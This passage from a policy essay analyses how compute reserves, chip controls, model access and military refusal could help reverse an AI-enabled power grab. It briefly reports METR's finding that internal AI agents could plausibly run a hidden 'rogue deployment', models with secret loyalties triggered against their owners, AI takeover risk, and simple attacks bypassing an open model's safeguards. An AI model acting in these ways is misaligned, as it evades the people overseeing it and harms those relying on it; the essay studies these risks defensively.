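The controller has to send people to seize a data centre, but large ones are few and easy to find. Seizure takes chips away from the controller's opponents and adds them to the controller's own supply. Cutting the power is easier but leaves the chips where they are. It works best against large sites, which can't run for long on stored fuel, while a small installation can run on a generator.

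Export controls work more slowly because they block new chips but don't affect installed ones. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, with changing exceptions, one of which allows sales of the H200. Tang and Tran (2026) judge in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that such sales help Chinese firms in the short term without slowing China's effort to make its own chips. Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s in China.

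Congress is close to tightening the rules. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three bills, none of them yet law, to the annual defence bill (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). One would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips to China for at least 18 months and target Chinese firms' remote use of chips in other countries. Another would restrict chipmaking machines. The third, the Chip Security Act, concerns the location of chips after export.

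All three bills target China and other countries of concern, but a future controller in Washington could use the same licensing system against an ally that sheltered its opponents. Past smuggling suggests this would only partly work. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, is about a third of all the computing power in China and many times what a reserve would need. But the buyers were beyond the reach of American police, and opponents inside the controller's own country would not be.

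A maker can also withhold software updates. This leaves security flaws open and could stop the chips from running new models. Holders can reduce the damage by keeping offline copies of the drivers, the firmware and the model itself.

Remote disabling would be much worse. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Nvidia has said that its chips contain no "kill switches" or backdoors. The Chip Security Act would require a way to check where exported chips are, but it doesn't require kill switches or backdoors. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. On-site audits are one of the permitted methods.

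Another method measures how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server at a known location. The server sends a signal, and the chip returns a cryptographic proof of its identity. Light travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. Transformer reports a think tank's estimate that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total.

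Jacob Feldgoise and his colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared five ways to check a chip's location. He told Tavenner (2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*) that only timed signals and physical inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In more than ten million simulated scenarios, timed signals always caught at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections did.

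Chipmakers are already moving in this direction. Congressman Bill Foster says Nvidia staff privately told him the company could build the tracking, although Nvidia's trade association had called the requirement potentially infeasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). On 30 November Nvidia announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software. Faisal reports that the software can track processors for American government audits.

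Location checks endanger a reversal because they produce a list of who has chips and roughly where. Under the Chip Security Act, that list would cover chips abroad, so it would help a controller in Washington pressure foreign holders more than it would help police find chips in Ohio. A location check can't switch a chip off by itself. That would also require firmware that stops the chip unless it receives a fresh permit. Anyone buying chips for a reserve should refuse those with such firmware, and should check that a few machines keep running when disconnected for longer than any permit could last.

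This creates a conflict, because location checks also help keep advanced chips away from authoritarian governments. In one possible compromise, an independent body could hold the location data and give the maker or the executive only the records of chips that seem to have gone missing.

### A minimum reserve

The size of the smallest useful reserve depends on which model it will run. Kimi K2 is a convenient example, although newer open models may be larger. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K2's trillion parameters fill about 1,000 GB. Eight H200 chips, with 141 GB of memory each, hold 1,128 GB, which barely fits the model and leaves little room for the working memory that each conversation needs. Sixteen chips fit in two servers and hold 2,256 GB, which leaves more than half the memory free.

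Each H200 draws up to 700 watts, so sixteen draw about 11 kilowatts. According to Epoch AI, a whole data centre uses roughly twice as much power as its chips, so the total is about 22 kilowatts. A diesel generator supplying that would burn around 150 litres a day, so a 5,000-litre tank would last about a month. If each chip costs $40,000 including its share of the server, the hardware costs $640,000. Electricity at 15 cents a kilowatt-hour adds about $30,000 a year.

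The number of users is harder to estimate. Suppose the sixteen chips together produce 5,000 tokens a second, which is probably cautious for a well-run installation, and each answer arrives at 25 tokens a second. The system can then write 200 answers at once. If office staff spend 5% of their time waiting for an answer, the system can serve 4,000 of them. AI agents that search for security flaws work without a break, so the same chips could support only 200 agents.

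| H200 chips | Power | Hardware cost | Office staff served | Or agents working non-stop | Compared with OpenAI's computing power, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22 kW | $0.6 million | 4,000 | 200 | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | $40 million | 250,000 | 12,500 | 0.06% |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | $400 million | 2.5 million | 125,000 | 0.6% |

The costs leave out buildings, staff and spare parts, and the user numbers could easily be three times too high or too low. Even so, the figures show that a city could afford to keep AI available to its courts and hospitals.

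A reserve also has to survive losses. If 1,000 working chips must remain after a controller captures any three of five regions, each region must hold 500, bringing the total to 2,500 chips and $100 million. All five regions would probably still use the same maker's chips and drivers, so a corrupted update could disable every site at once. Two of the regions should delay each update by a few weeks, or use another maker's chips if they can afford the extra engineering.

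Idle chips lose value and their operators get out of practice, so a reserve should do ordinary work until someone needs it. The best test is to have local staff run it on their own for a weekend, disconnected from the internet, the grid and the vendor's accounts.

### Building more of it elsewhere

Longview Philanthropy, a grantmaker, included computing power in democracies among twelve priorities in 2026. Its *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed on 2 July, argues that power is less likely to become dangerously concentrated if allied democracies share the computing power behind advanced AI instead of leaving it to one country. Longview also wants those democracies to stay well ahead of authoritarian rivals. These aims can conflict, since the quickest way to stay ahead may be to build still more computing power in the United States.

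Longview was offering to fund work such as research on where computing power is and how its location affects the concentration of power, not the construction of data centres. Its typical grants run from $100,000 to $2 million a year. It is still largely unclear how much a wider geographical spread would help.

Construction costs far more. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* (2026) estimates that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, or more than 5% of its value. That implies a value of up to $10 billion for a site that could power about 70,000 H200s. In the Carnegie model, connecting sites quickly matters more than cheap energy or tax breaks. An allied government that wants its own capacity could therefore start by speeding up permits and grid connections, which costs it much less than subsidies.

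Allied data centres would help most against a controller whose police can't reach them. If a president seized power in one country, a court in exile or a foreign parliament could run its AI in another, though people still inside the first country would need a working connection to it. An ally gains less if it only hosts buildings for the big American cloud companies, because a controller in Washington could pressure the owners. For this purpose, local ownership and local engineers matter more than the total capacity of the data centres in the country.

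Public clusters raise a similar problem. Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, proposes a research commons for open science, in which universities, industry and public bodies share enough computing power for frontier AI research. He concedes that it would not match the largest labs' budgets. As one machine under one board, it would add only one holder of computing power. Spending the same money on separate machines, each with a different legal owner, would do more to help reverse a power grab, but would be worse for training large models.

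Some American states have started on public computing clusters. California's 2025 AI safety law set up a consortium to plan one called CalCompute, and New York's Empire AI gives several universities a shared machine in Buffalo. A president can't simply dismiss a state university's engineers, so the staff running such machines would be more independent of the president than those at a federal laboratory. Their funding would be less independent, because many universities depend on federal research grants. The machines would also offer little protection against a governor. Universities have enough daily work to keep the chips busy, and a written rule could set who gets priority in an emergency. However, campuses are open to many people, and their computer security is often poor.

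Training over the internet would avoid the need for a big machine. In ordinary training, thousands of chips in one place exchange results after every step, which requires very fast links. Newer methods let each site train its own copy for many steps and then send the others a compressed record of what changed. The Covenant-72B report of March 2026 describes participants in different places training a model with 72 billion parameters this way on about 1.1 trillion tokens. It calls the run the largest of its kind up to then, though someone may have surpassed it since. By the six-operations rule, the run took about 5 × 10²³ operations, a sixth of what Kimi K2 needed.

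That is impressive for scattered volunteers, and there is no single building to raid. But such a run would be hard to repeat after a seizure, because it would take months over networks the controller might monitor or cut. A hostile participant could also send corrupted updates. Distributed training makes more sense as a way to produce independent models before a seizure, or to let groups in several free countries pool their chips after one.

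### A thousand chips against millions

A controller with the computing power that OpenAI was using in December 2025 could run more than 1,700 copies of a model for every copy its opponents ran on a reserve of 1,000 chips. The controller might also have a better model, since the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months. Critics can reasonably ask what the opponents would gain from the reserve.

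For much of the work, the ratio of the reserve's computing power to the other side's doesn't matter. Running a payroll takes the same amount of computation whether the other side has a thousand chips or a million, and so does checking a video for signs of forgery, at least until the forgeries become too good to detect. The size of the reserve needed for these tasks depends on how many staff and services it has to support.

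Contests such as network defence are different, because the attacker can use extra copies to search for flaws in more places and needs to find only one that the defender missed. A thousand times as many copies probably won't find a thousand times as many flaws, since many will find the same ones, but nobody knows how quickly the advantage levels off. Defenders can reduce what they have to protect by disconnecting whatever doesn't need a network and running essential equipment by hand. A small reserve of computing power would be close to useless in a race to invent new weapons.

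Only large holders could make a difference there, and how many remain depends on who has seized power. The head of Google would start with about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, and the holders of the other three quarters would have both the means and a strong motive to resist. An American president who took every chip in the country would have about 72%. Excluding China's tenth, the remaining 18% would be around 3 million H100-equivalents, some of them owned by American companies. That is far more than any planned reserve but only a quarter of the president's total. Most other countries have few chips, so a prime minister who seized power in one of them would have to rent AI from foreign companies, which could close the account.

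A fixed reserve becomes a smaller share of the world's computing power as the total grows. Broadcom shipped Google's TPU chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which is more than OpenAI's entire capacity nine months earlier. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Replacing a quarter of a 1,000-chip reserve each year would cost about $10 million. That would keep its services running on reasonably modern hardware but fall far short of preserving its share of the world total.

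## Access to capable AI models

A reserve of chips is only useful with a model to run on it. Most developers of the best models, including Anthropic and OpenAI, keep the parameters (the *weights*) of those models on servers they control and sell access over the internet. Others, including Moonshot AI, publish their weights. If someone seized power, a hospital that relied on paid access might lose its AI within a day, but it could keep using any model whose weights it had already saved.

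### Four ways to hold a model

*Downloaded weights* are the hardest to take away, because the developer of an open-weight model cannot switch off copies running on other people's machines. Even if a controller made possession a crime, ordered websites to delete the file and searched the known data centres, one overlooked disk would be enough to restore the model wherever there are chips to run it. Kimi K2, for example, fits on a portable disk.

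Published weights also help with ordinary shortages of computing capacity. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand had overwhelmed its computers. The company planned to publish the weights within days, which would let other organisations host the model (Krywko, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, 2026).

*Escrow* means leaving a closed model's weights with a third party, who releases them to named bodies if a stated event happens, such as the developer closing the courts' account. Software buyers have long made such arrangements for source code, in case a supplier goes bankrupt. Escrow seems to be untried for frontier models. A controller could block the release by arresting the third party or getting a court order. A controller who runs the AI company could also deposit a damaged or outdated file, so the third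 party would have to load and test every deposit.

One protection is to encrypt the weights and split the key among five trustees in different places. Suppose the controller has a 40% chance of capturing each trustee. If any three trustees can rebuild the key, the controller has a 32% chance of capturing the three needed to block release of the weights. If any two can rebuild it, the controller must capture four, and the chance drops to 9%. But a thief then has to corrupt only two trustees to get the weights.

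A *contract for a hosted service* is the usual arrangement, and the easiest to end. On 12 June 2026, the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company concluded that it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but objected that the demonstration it had reviewed turned up only a few minor, known flaws. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and the company planned to start restoring access the next day, according to a notice reproduced in Willison (2026). American customers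 therefore lost access to both models for more than two weeks, although the order applied only to foreign nationals.

The June order was not part of a power grab, but someone attempting one from Washington could use the same legal route. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls and advises companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. Such checks would have kept the models running for Americans. They would also let a later government cut off selected groups with less protest, because everyone else would keep access.

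A hosted service can also get worse without shutting down. Konwinski recounts that Anthropic adopted a policy that could silently degrade some answers when users appeared to be training competing AI, then reversed it after researchers complained. Whoever controls the service could do the same to a court's legal searches, and the judges might not notice for months. Courts can guard against this by asking the service the same questions every week and comparing its answers with those from a downloaded model.

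*Supervised access* lets a named outside body examine a model on the company's terms. In early 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had such access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. Outsiders with such access might also spot a model's hidden loyalty or a sudden jump in capability before a power grab. But they couldn't use the model to run a hospital, and the company can end their access by cancelling a few passwords.

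The company may also control what the evaluators publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers go faster. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. This term is worth copying because outsiders can then treat a sudden increase in redactions as a warning.

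### How far behind the available models are

People with only open-weight models would be about three months behind a controller with the best closed model, by one recent measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open-weight model's score on an index of AI capability and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any public model, at 368.

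Some holders will therefore face a longer lag than others. An American state government worried about a hidden loyalty to Beijing might choose Ergo over Kimi and accept a lag of six months instead of three. If it worried more about Washington or Amazon's management, it might prefer Kimi.

Open-weight models are further behind in cybersecurity, where a controller's opponents would most need a good model. The best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, scores as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October). In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two organisations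 used different tests, so these figures don't show that the lag grew between July and October.

*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, probably because developers, deliberately or not, tune their models to tests they can see. A regional government should therefore try a model on its own benefit claims and network before relying on it. An older model will do for many jobs, and it may not need special hardware. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match frontier models from a year or less earlier.

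All these comparisons leave out unreleased models. Raschka notes that AI companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and a forecaster quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that their internal models are more powerful than their public ones. The head of an AI company would have access to the internal model. If that model were two months ahead of the best public one, opponents using Kimi K3.1 Pro would be five months behind the company head.

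But those opponents might not have to rely on Kimi, since rival AI companies could offer them better models. If they were opposing a US president who ordered all the American companies to close the opponents' accounts, they would have only the models they had already downloaded and whatever foreign companies were willing to sell them.

### Why a constant lag can hide a growing gap

A lag in months measures how long ago the leader had the same capability, not how much better the leader has become since. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) distinguishes the lag from this absolute gap and reports that in June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on one index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, while the best closed model scored 60. The absolute gap is the lag multiplied by the speed of progress, so if progress doubles in speed, a lag of three months covers as much improvement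 as six months did before.

METR estimates that Anthropic's models are now improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may not apply to messier work. At 1.4 times the earlier pace, a three-month lag in access equals about four months of earlier progress, and at 2.9 times it equals nearly nine.

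The lag has held fairly steady. Epoch AI put it at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, and Raschka's method, which uses a different index, gives three in December. Open-weight developers have roughly kept pace so far. They might not after a power grab, because whoever seized power could cut off their chips, hire away or arrest their staff, or forbid them to publish.

If the leader keeps improving at twice the old pace for another year, the gap at the end will depend on how much the other developers improve in that time.

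| What open-weight models do over the year | Lag after a year | Gap in months of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Keep up with the leader | 3 months | 6 |
| Improve at the old pace | 9 months | 18 |
| Stop improving | 15 months | 30 |

The last row also applies to anyone relying on a file downloaded before the seizure. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December. The file doesn't wear out, so its holding time could be many years for a payroll office, but it might be only months for network defence.

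Leads can also widen suddenly. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was much better than its predecessors. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an online analysis, suggests that an unusually large training run could explain the jump. If so, progress might slow down again, but a single large run could still give a controller several months' extra lead at a bad moment.

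### Who should get access

Davidson and his co-authors at Forethought advise AI companies to prevent exclusive access by sharing capabilities with several independent parties. They don't propose giving every capability to everyone. The capabilities they worry about differ in how dangerous they are and in who could use them to check a controller, so each could have its own list of recipients. The table gives one possible set of lists.

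| Capability | Possible recipients | Use against a power grab | Danger of wider sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military research | Separate armed services, the legislature's defence staff, close allies | Shows whether a secret weapons programme is feasible and how to counter it | Very high |
| Cyber | Software makers, power companies, hospitals, regional governments | Finds and repairs flaws before an attack | High |
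| AI research | Rival developers, outside evaluators, public institutes | Finds hidden loyalties, builds replacement models | High, since it also speeds up the race |
| Strategy | Legislatures, courts, opposition parties, news organisations | Exposes legal loopholes and plans to exploit them | Fairly low |

Capabilities within one model are hard to separate. A company can train a public version to refuse questions about viruses or exploits, but a model that is good at reading law is probably also good at planning a campaign. Giving different customers different capabilities therefore works best through hosted services, where the company can apply separate filters to each customer. Hosted services are also the ones a controller can shut off fastest.

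Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposes a simpler rule in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence: any model that an AI company uses internally must be on sale to anyone. She adds a second rule, that companies train their models to obey the law instead of the company, and says a third party would have to verify both.

Cotra's rule would make exclusive access much harder to hide. An outside buyer could see roughly what the company's staff can do, and the police, the legislature and rival companies could buy the same model. But Mowshowitz's forecaster roughly estimates that the staff would still have about 10,000 times as much computing power as an outside user. They might also have a version without safeguards, which no company would sell to the public. A verifier would therefore have to compare the internal and external versions and track how much computing power each executive uses.

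The rule also stops working once a new ruler seizes power and orders the company to close accounts. It helps in the months before, when buyers can use the model to repair software, examine government decisions and train staff. Access after the seizure would have to come from downloaded weights or escrow.

Legislatures, courts and auditors need their own access to capable models. Otherwise, a head of government who automates the ministries could be the only one with tools fast enough to follow what the ministries are doing. Forethought recommends building technical capacity in the legislature as well as the executive. A legislature could sign its own contracts with two competing companies, pay for them from its own budget and keep a downloaded model as a fallback. For 2,000 staff at $200 a month per subscription, the two contracts would cost $9.6 million a year. Sharing the executive's general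 contract would be cheaper, but a minister could then cut off the legislature's access.

Konwinski's research commons would give independent scientists access to state-of-the-art models as well as computing power. He argues that safety comes from error correction, as in medicine and aviation, where outsiders can challenge assumptions and find mistakes. He also hopes that a tighter budget will push the commons' researchers towards better designs. The commons would help reverse a power grab mainly because these researchers would know how to train a capable model and have a full record of how they trained theirs.

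### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic tried a form of selective access in 2026, when it gave trusted defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing instead of selling the model to the public. Mythos Preview was the first model that could build sophisticated cyber exploits from start to finish on its own, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

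The head start lasted about five months. By September, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which had strong capabilities of the same kind. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic sells a competing product, so it has an interest in this comparison, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

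*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) had already argued in June that open-weight models were making it pointless to restrict such abilities to well-meaning users. This is right about permanent restriction, but five months is a long time to repair software in. The repairs also last, because no government order to Anthropic can bring back a flaw that a hospital has already patched. Temporary access to a strong model can therefore leave a lasting defence if the recipients use it promptly.

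Project Glasswing was a weaker safeguard against a power grab. Anthropic chose the recipients and could have dropped any of them, and the June order shows that the government could have ended access for all of them at once. If Anthropic was using the model for its own work in April, Cotra's rule would have forced it to either sell the model to everyone, including attackers, or stop using it. A better rule for dangerous models might require companies to share them with a fixed list of institutions, including some that neither the company nor the head of government can remove. It might also require companies to sell the models to the public once the worst flaws are repaired.

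### The case for keeping AI in few hands

Many people who take AI risk seriously think that spreading powerful models is the greater danger. A single bad actor can do enormous harm with cyber or biological weapons, so each additional holder of a powerful model adds to the risk. If 1,000 organisations have a dangerous model and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misusing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 63%. With ten such organisations, it is 1%. When a developer publishes the weights, there may be millions of users, and some will certainly want to do harm.

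The evidence on open-weight models supports this worry. The nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 a set of offensive cyber tasks and dual-use biology tasks, which can serve medicine or weapons, and the model refused none of them (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*). In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working one-click exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users, so even careful users with automatic updates would have been exposed.

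Publishing a model also can't be undone. If a company later learns that the model helps people make a virus, it can't recall the copies, whereas a company that was too cautious can still release its model later. This is a good reason to delay even when the risk seems small.

Theft is a second problem. A rival state that steals a frontier model's weights gets for almost nothing what cost the developer billions of dollars. Each new holder, whether an escrow agent, a regional data centre or an allied ministry, gives spies another target, and the weights are only as secure as the least careful holder keeps them. If the thief is an authoritarian government, sharing meant to protect one democracy could strengthen a regime that its own people already cannot control.

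The third argument is that sharing models or research tightens the race between developers. A company with a six-month lead can spend some of that time checking whether its model is safe, but one with a one-week lead probably won't. Cotra, who wants to prevent companies from gaining too much power, concedes that keeping several of them at the same level conflicts with preventing AI itself from taking over, because a tighter race leaves less time for safety work. Safeguards against human plotters would hardly matter after an AI takeover, and METR's finding about rogue deployments suggests that the safety work needed to prevent one is not finished.

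Together, these points make a serious case for one well-guarded project, perhaps run by a government, that would have no domestic rival to race against and only one set of weights to protect.

### Sharing among several trusted parties

Most of this case is against publishing weights, which is only one way to spread access. A legislature, a supreme court, an auditor and a few allied governments could all use a hosted model without storing the weights, so there would be no extra copies to steal. In the example above, ten vetted users have a 1% chance of misuse in a year, which a planner can weigh against the risk that one group has sole use of the model.

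The need for sharing also varies by subject. The ability to design viruses has the greatest potential for mass death, but it is almost unnecessary for reversing a power grab and of little use to a restored government. Developers could remove it from shared models with little effect on the courts or hospitals. Cyber is the difficult case because finding a flaw takes the same skill whether the aim is to repair it or attack it. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders too.

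Keeping American models closed doesn't prevent misuse of the Chinese models that anyone can already download. The risk of misuse is therefore a reason to withhold only the capabilities that downloadable models still lack, and the closed models lead by only a few months. That lead matters, as the 10,000 vulnerabilities found through Project Glasswing suggest, but it is a reason to delay release rather than to keep models closed permanently.

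A single central project would give whoever ran it exclusive access from the first day. Forethought judges the risk of a power grab to be significantly higher when only one project develops frontier AI. If a government ran the project, the head of government, whom nonplus already considers the most likely controller, would have lawful authority over it. The race with foreign developers would continue. Forethought advises avoiding centralisation unless other risks make it necessary, and making any central project coup-proof in advance.

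The racing argument is harder to answer. Giving courts and auditors access to a hosted model barely affects the race, because they don't build competing models, but sharing AI research with rival developers clearly does. Someone who thinks misaligned AI is a much more likely disaster than a power grab could reasonably accept hosted access and reject research sharing. That would leave fewer independent developers, so it would be more important for outside evaluators to have access that the company can't cancel.

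### When a lead becomes decisive

Others argue that if the controller's AI is far better, everyone else's models will be useless however many people hold them. According to Cotra, the leading companies have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years, but once AI does most AI research, the same few months could separate a superhuman system from ones that can't defend against it. People might then have to rely on the leading model, such as Claude, to protect them from that same model.

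How large the controller's lead must be to matter depends on the task. As with computing power, a lead matters little for routine office work and a great deal for network defence. In 2026, for the five months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, people who had only open-weight models lacked a cyberattack capability that Anthropic and its chosen partners had. As a rough estimate, a lead of about half a year at the present pace, or one year at the earlier pace, seems enough to put a connected, unpatched network at serious risk.

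The thresholds below are estimates, and only the middle row has much evidence behind it.

| Controller's lead, in months of earlier progress | Jobs for which others' models would probably fail | Jobs they could still do |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Few, unless a new ability has just appeared | Nearly all, with somewhat more errors |
| About 12 | Defending connected systems with unrepaired flaws | Office work, legal research, most checks for forgery |
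| 24 or more | Most network defence, finding hidden loyalties, detecting the best forgeries | Routine work on machines disconnected from the network |

If Anthropic's pace has doubled, today's three-month lag on general tests is close to the first row. If progress in cybersecurity has also doubled in speed, which nobody has shown, a lag of six to seven months there would be just past the second row. A three-month lag would reach the third row if progress became eight times as fast as it was before October 2025.

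This could happen soon. Lorica writes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, and Mowshowitz says that a naive extrapolation puts AI that improves itself without human help less than a year away. Such extrapolations have a poor record in many fields, and AI research may run short of chips or experiments worth running. Still, people planning a reserve shouldn't assume the gap will stay as it is.

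Even a 24-month lead would not remove the physical obstacles that Steckler describes. But the objection is right that models alone won't protect anyone from a controller with a very large lead. A reversal would then depend mainly on people the controller still needed refusing to cooperate, and on equipment with no network connection.

Researchers could replace the guesses in the table with measurements by building a copy of a hospital's network, having an older model defend it against a newer one, and repeating the exercise with age gaps of three, six, twelve and eighteen months. The results would show at what age a stored model stops being useful for defence, and how much longer it stays useful if the hospital disconnects equipment or repairs flaws beforehand.

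### One model in many places

Dispersal fails in a different way if everyone holds the same model and that model has a secret loyalty. Forethought points out that an entire AI workforce could descend from a few compromised systems. Five regions might download the same model, adapt it to local needs and run it on separate chips with separate staff, yet a single trigger could cause a common-cause failure by turning all five copies against their owners.

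Suppose two models from different developers each have an independent 5% chance of a secret loyalty. The chance that both are compromised, leaving nobody with a trustworthy model, is 0.25%, but the chance that at least one is compromised is nearly 10%, up from 5% with a single model. Adding the second model therefore helps only if neither can do much damage alone. For example, a region could have one model propose changes to its network and the other review them, with a person approving anything important.

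Models from different companies may also be less independent than they look. Developers often train a new model on a stronger model's answers, a practice called *distillation*, and two models distilled from the same model could share its faults. Holders should ask where the training data came from as well as who made the model.

Investigators can compare newer models with old copies, although the old copies will be weaker and might already contain a loyalty. If a university stores a model in 2026, records the file's digital fingerprint and checks it before use, nobody can add a loyalty to that copy in 2028 without being detected. A library could keep every major open-weight release on two sets of disks in different countries for a few thousand dollars a year.

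## Armed forces with human officers and divided command

A region that owns its chips and its copy of a model can quickly lose both if the controller sends soldiers to take them. But the soldiers have to be willing to go, and until now nobody planning to seize power could assume they would be.

### Questioning, delay and refusal

A military turns one large order into thousands of small ones. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) gives the example of an order to take and hold an island, which lower-ranking officers turn into instructions to steer a ship to certain coordinates or prepare a landing craft. This works only if nearly everyone obeys, but militaries also leave their members a little room for judgment. An officer can question an order that doesn't fit local conditions, carry out a reckless one slowly, or refuse one that is plainly illegal.

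Officers rarely refuse orders openly, because doing so can end a career or a life, but they can still defeat a controller through delay. An officer can take up time by asking what an order is for, which forces the superior to either admit an illegal purpose or stay vague. Officers can also work slowly, which looks much like ordinary confusion and so is hard to punish. Delay matters because a power grab usually has a deadline, such as the hour when parliament meets or the moment other units pick a side.

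### Seoul, 3 December 2024

At about 10:30 that night, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television. South Korea's constitution obliges the president to lift martial law if a majority of all lawmakers demands it, so Yoon had to keep at least 150 of the 300 out of the chamber. Prosecutors said he had tried to create a pretext two months earlier by sending drones to Pyongyang to provoke North Korea. On 4 December 2026, an appeals court reduced his sentence over the drones from 30 years to 23, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026).

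The Constitutional Court's verdict of April 2025, available in English in The Korea Herald's *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, describes the night. On Yoon's instructions, the defence minister sent troops to the National Assembly. Some arrived by helicopter, and some broke windows to enter the main building. Yoon told the special forces commander to break down the doors and drag people out, because the Assembly did not yet seem to have a quorum. He phoned the national police chief six times. The police closed the gates, so some lawmakers climbed the walls and others never got in. The defence minister also told the head of military counterintelligence to locate 14 people, including the speaker and party leaders, for possible arrest.

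Several officers slowed the operation. The special forces' helicopters needed permission to enter restricted airspace over Seoul. Colonel Kim Moon-sang of the Capital Defense Command told a parliamentary committee that he had withheld it because nobody would tell him the purpose of the flight. This delayed the special forces by about 40 minutes. Another colonel in the same command, Cho Sung-hyun, testified to the Constitutional Court that his superior had ordered him to go in and bring the lawmakers out. He replied that his unit couldn't do this alone, and he told the troops following him to wait on the far side of a bridge.

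About two and a half hours after the declaration, all 190 lawmakers in the chamber voted to end martial law, and the cabinet lifted it before dawn. The 40 minutes were therefore more than a quarter of the time Yoon had before the vote. The court credited the quick vote to the citizens who resisted and to the soldiers and police who carried out their orders only passively.

South Korea's Constitutional Court unanimously removed Yoon from office, and in February 2026 a criminal court sentenced him to life in prison for insurrection. He has appealed that sentence, according to *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Kim, 2026). The Supreme Court has upheld a separate seven-year sentence, which he received partly for using the presidential guards to resist arrest. The guards, who worked directly for him, turned investigators away on 3 January 2025, but most of them stood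 aside twelve days later.

Seoul shows how human forces can stop a seizure in its first hours, before anyone needs to reverse it. It is less clear how much of the soldiers' slowness came from conscience, because the planners had told so few people that many soldiers arrived without knowing their task, and crowds and parliamentary staff blocked their way. A better-prepared president might have chosen replacements for the two colonels months earlier.

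### When soldiers change sides

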